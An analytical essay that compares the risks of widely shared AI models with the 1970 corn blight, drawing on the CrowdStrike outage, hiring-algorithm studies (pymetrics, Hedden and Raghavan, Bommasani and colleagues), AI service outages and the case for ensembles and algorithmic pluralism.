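An error in a shared AI model does not spread from one user to another as blight spreads between plants. This makes AI safer in one respect, because a rare error stays rare instead of growing into an epidemic. It also limits what diversity can achieve. A resistant corn plant helps protect its neighbours, but hospitals that keep a flawed diagnostic model are no better off when others drop it. If the share of hospitals using the model falls from 85 to 50 percent, the number of patients harmed falls only in proportion, by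 about 41 percent.

The disadvantage is that there may be no warning. The blight took about six months to spread from southern Florida to Ontario, and plant pathologists could follow it north. A flaw in a shared model is already present wherever the model is used, so every user may run into it on the same day.

The crop comparison fits much better when someone is trying to exploit the system. Race T gained an enormous advantage from T cytoplasm only because so much of the country's corn had it. Likewise, a weakness in a widely used model is worth more to an attacker than one in a rare model. Unlike a fungus, attackers can also search for a weakness on purpose, learn from failed attempts and tell others what worked. Developers can offset some of this by searching for the same weaknesses before they release a model, but the crop comparison probably still understates the danger of deliberate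 attacks.

Job applicants exploit a shared system in a milder way when they learn to score well on a test without getting better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan describe an earlier model in which this works best when there is only one test. Using several tests reduces the benefit but does not remove it, because an applicant can still concentrate on one employer's test.

AI systems can also pass errors to one another, for example when one agent acts on another's report or when a developer trains a model on text that an older model wrote. The arithmetic of crop epidemics then applies again. Suppose other systems use each wrong output three times on average. If half of those uses repeat the error, each error leads to 1.5 more and the error spreads. If different models or human checkers catch it 70 percent of the time, each error leads to only 0.9 more and the error dies out. In a chain like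 this, a system that rejects the error also protects the systems that would have relied on its output, as a resistant plant protects its neighbors.

### Repairs and faults through the same channel

Seed companies couldn't produce enough normal-cytoplasm seed for the whole country until 1972. A company that runs a model on its own computers can return to an earlier version within hours, and its customers don't have to do anything. This is a large advantage over corn if someone has noticed the problem and the earlier version doesn't have it too.

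But the company can send out a fault just as quickly. The best-known example comes from ordinary security software. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, makes a program called a sensor, which watches a customer's computers for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), at 04:09 Universal Time on 19 July 2024 the company sent its Windows sensors a file for collecting information about possible new attack techniques. The file contained an error that CrowdStrike's checking software had missed because of a bug. Sensors that loaded the file tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

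CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million computers (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024). Withdrawing it did not restart the machines that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later. That figure includes sensors that never crashed, so it does not show how long the affected computers took to recover.

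Deliberately staying on an older version of CrowdStrike's sensor did not necessarily protect a customer from the faulty file. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update, over which they had much less control. It reached any Windows computer that was online at the time and running version 7.11 of the sensor or later.

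CrowdStrike promised to release such files gradually in future. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Gradual release works well against faults that show up immediately. It would not have caught the flaw in T cytoplasm, which stayed hidden until race T arrived, and it would not catch an AI model's flaw if it appeared only in rare cases. CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of the same type without trouble, so a good record does not guarantee that the next release is safe.

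The faulty file was configuration data and was unrelated to the AI models in CrowdStrike's sensor. But hosted AI models carry a similar risk, because one company can change the model for all its customers at once.

Open-weight models are different because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a copy and run it. The developer cannot break these copies with a bad update, but it also cannot recall or repair them. If it publishes a corrected version, only the users who install it benefit, as with the patch for Slammer.

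A flawed open-weight model is harder to remove from use than a flawed corn hybrid. Farmers bought new hybrid seed every year, so T cytoplasm disappeared from their fields soon after companies stopped selling it. An open-weight model can stay in use for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### Who would notice

Corn blight turned leaves brown, and in Worf's Wisconsin fields healthy rows stood beside the blighted ones. A shared AI error may not allow such a comparison. If every bank uses a model that wrongly rejects the same kind of borrower, none of them lends to those people or finds out that they would have repaid.

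A single employer also can't easily notice a shared error. If it rejects 42 percent of its applicants, it can't tell whether other employers are rejecting the same people. Even a company that holds all the records can miss a problem by combining them. At the hiring company pymetrics, the models recommended 58.3 percent of applications from white people and 52.5 percent of those from Black people. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, and American regulators usually look for discrimination only when it falls below 0.8. Pymetrics' researchers had published combined figures of this kind and found nothing to worry about.

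Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 percent had a ratio significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants, and about a quarter of applications from Black people went to those positions. National corn yields similarly hid the damage in the Southeast.

An AI system is much easier to investigate than a crop. Nobody could regrow the 1970 crop in a dry summer to separate the effects of the blight from those of the weather, but Bommasani and colleagues could run the same people's data through hundreds of saved models, including models for jobs those people had never applied for. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes every decision than when the result depends on many algorithms and on the order in which firms hire.

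However, outsiders can run such tests only if the company lets them. Pymetrics agreed to share its data, but few other companies have done so, and the researchers' access ended in December 2025. Testers can also only look for problems they have thought of. Hooker missed the danger of T cytoplasm in his 1963 trial because he used the wrong strain of the fungus. Shared AI errors are therefore likely to be harder to notice than corn blight, though easier to study once somebody suspects them.

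### What could replace a failed system

Seed companies still had normal-cytoplasm lines when the blight came because they needed them to maintain the sterile lines. A company that adopts AI usually has no such reason to keep its old method. It could fall back on another company's model, an older version, simpler software or its own staff, but maintaining any of these costs money even when it isn't needed.

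There is some evidence that other models usually remain available when one fails. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ookla, which measures internet performance. Ookla examined problems that American users reported with four AI services, and counted a disruption day whenever a service had more than ten times its median number of reports. It counted 51 disruption days in the first three months of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

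The other three services had 12 disruption days between them, so on at least 27 of Claude's 39 disruption days, none of the others had one. A customer who was able to switch would usually have had an undisrupted alternative. The counts are a poor ranking of reliability, though, because Ookla compared each service with its own median over more than 15 months. A service whose user numbers were growing fast would cross the threshold more easily towards the end of that period.

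ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called this unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI had a routing error and fixed it after about half an hour, but ChatGPT had more trouble later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. Some Grok services were down for three and a half hours.

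Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, and they may have been a coincidence. But rival AI companies sometimes share equipment. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to use a SpaceX data centre. A customer who keeps Claude as a substitute for Grok may therefore depend on SpaceX for both.

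Another AI service may be online and still not be an adequate substitute. If all the users of a failed service moved to a rival at once, the rival might run short of computing power, just as seed companies ran short of normal seed for 1971. The rival's model may also make many of the same mistakes, which would be a serious problem if customers were leaving because of an error rather than an outage.

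Human skill may be the hardest reserve to keep. Detasselling was casual summer work that seed companies taught to new workers every year, so they could easily expand it again. Reading medical scans or judging loan applications takes much longer to learn, and outage counts do not show how many organisations still have people who can do it. Dependence is already considerable in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues note that by 2023 more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. They think a long failure at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers. Organisations that rely on AI probably have a weaker reserve than the seed companies did.

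### Different products with the same part inside

The corn comparison works best when sharing is hidden, because AI products with different names may use the same model. At pymetrics, 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model. Hospitals or banks that buy differently branded assistants may also share a model.

AI products that share a model may also share training data, a cloud provider or security software, and a customer who changes one of these may keep the others. In corn, only one shared part made the plants vulnerable to race T, and once pathologists had identified it, breeders knew which of their lines had it.

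The CrowdStrike failure shows how easily people can overlook a shared part. Microsoft stressed in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the fault was not its own. Because the problem was in another company's program, less than 1 percent of Windows computers received the faulty file. Macs and Linux computers did not get it and kept working. Yet London's Gatwick Airport had to warn passengers of possible delays, so a component's market share is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

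### When one person's rejection is another's job

A crop failure reduces the total harvest, but an employer that rejects one applicant usually hires another. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this difference refutes the best-known objection to algorithmic monoculture, which is that it leaves more people rejected everywhere.

Critics often assume that each employer rejects the same percentage of applicants whether or not it shares an algorithm with others. Under that assumption, independent decisions leave far fewer people without a job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that this requires many more jobs when employers decide independently. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people miss out either way.

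They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Suppose every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C gets no job in the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 (6 × 6) possible pairs of rankings. The table shows how many of these pairs leave C without a job.

| First firm's top choice | First firm's possible rankings | Second firm's rankings that leave C out | Pairs |
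|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 (B above C) | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 (A above C) | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, which is one-third, the same as 2 out of 6.

Some critics worry more about whole groups. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten if it ranks them all at the bottom. But if all rankings are random, 90 separate algorithms are just as likely to shut out that group. They don't all have to rank it at the bottom because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, someone can come second in every ranking and still not get a job.

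This is correct, but that probability is only about one in 17 trillion, so it matters little in practice. A group of this size is likely to miss out entirely only if the algorithms are biased against it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, using a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while using separate ones might not.

Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm gives some people no chance at all. Hedden and Raghavan answer that even if fairness requires chances in proportion to merit, a system that gives everyone some chance can be further from this ideal than one that gives some people none. Suppose two candidates should have chances of 90 and 10 percent. An algorithm that always picks the stronger one is off by 10 percentage points for each candidate, while a coin toss is off by 40.

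The argument about fixed jobs is convincing for hiring, at least as a correction to the simple percentages. It is only approximate, because employers who all pursue the same candidates may leave some positions empty. It does not work where the number of good outcomes is not fixed. For example, if a model misdiagnoses one patient, nobody else gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan think lending and college admissions are roughly like hiring, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

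### What critics can still say

The pymetrics study measured who passed the first screening, not who got a job. Pymetrics recommended anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, so the number of recommendations could vary even if the number of jobs did not. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screening is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that it can bring confidence and interview practice.

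Critics can reply that it still matters who is left out, and for how long. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that a long period without work makes future interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent job performance. But people without a job have no recent performance to show, so such an algorithm could favour those it helped hire the year before. Separate algorithms could have the same fault, and neither side has data showing which system is worse.

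*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) predates Hedden and Raghavan's work but offers a more basic reply. It borrows from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a decision that controls access to many opportunities a "bottleneck". A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if failing it excludes people entirely instead of putting them at a mild disadvantage.

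Jain and colleagues describe an imaginary society in which warriors get all the wealth and respect, and a contest at age sixteen determines who becomes one. The number of places is fixed, so changing the contest cannot produce more warriors. But relying on a single contest makes its flaws more harmful, because children with talents it does not measure have no other way to show them. Jain and colleagues want several ways of assessing people and more kinds of success, so that a child who throws a javelin badly can become a scribe or a craftsman.

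Adding more algorithms would achieve only part of this. If ten employers used ten different algorithms to measure the same narrow set of abilities, the same children would probably fail all of them. But Jain and colleagues are right that counting how many people miss out doesn't settle whether so much should depend on one test.

### Diversity inside one system

Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. They accept that separate algorithms together contain more information than a shared one that is no better than any of them, and so can outperform it.

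In a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, each firm's score for a candidate is the candidate's true value plus an independent error. A candidate gets an offer if their highest score passes a common threshold. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100 percent, provided that very large errors are rare. If such errors are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and hiring becomes close to random.

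Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms make correlated errors in practice, which reduces the benefit of having them. They also think competition limits the damage, because a firm can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that, when firms choose their own methods, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible total. That is a weak guarantee, although they say the loss is usually much smaller.

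Employers have a better incentive to differ from one another than seed companies had. A seed company that avoided T cytoplasm paid for detasselling every year and benefited only if there was a blight. An employer with good independent information can benefit every time it hires.

A shared system may stop learning, which is perhaps the objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling. Suppose people choose between two options, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option happens to do badly early on, people stop choosing it, and nobody discovers the mistake. Several groups that keep separate records are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate records to leave people wrong about which option is better.

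In farming, an exception can provide this kind of information, as the Pioneer hybrid without T cytoplasm did for Indiana farmers in 1970.

In practice, large online platforms try out less promising options, and some users ignore recommendations. Hiring also forces some experimentation, because two firms cannot hire the same person. Even so, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates.

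An ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one, can remove much of this disadvantage. In the same simulation, an ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information chose considerably better candidates than the separate algorithms did, and society ended up knowing roughly as much about which candidates were best.

In another of their simulations, the true values of 1,000 candidates had a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 25 such estimates reduces the error to 0.1, but only to about 0.29 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. An ensemble therefore needs members that make different mistakes.

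Crops have no equivalent of an ensemble. Each plant has only one cytoplasm, so about half the plants in a field of blended seed in 1971 were still susceptible. An ensemble can use all its members' information in every decision, and this is one of the clearest ways AI could be safer than corn.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would always be practical. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might use applicants' social media, but a central developer may not think it worth paying for both. Combining many hiring managers' judgments would mean asking all of them about each candidate, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. It may also be hard to make a shared system experiment for everyone's long-term benefit, because nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse just to help later customers.

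An ensemble is still a single system. It can correct its members' separate mistakes, but a fault in the step that combines their outputs, or an outage at the company that runs the ensemble, would affect every user. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations do not include such failures. To protect against them, an organisation would still need a second system that runs separately, or people who can do the work without one.
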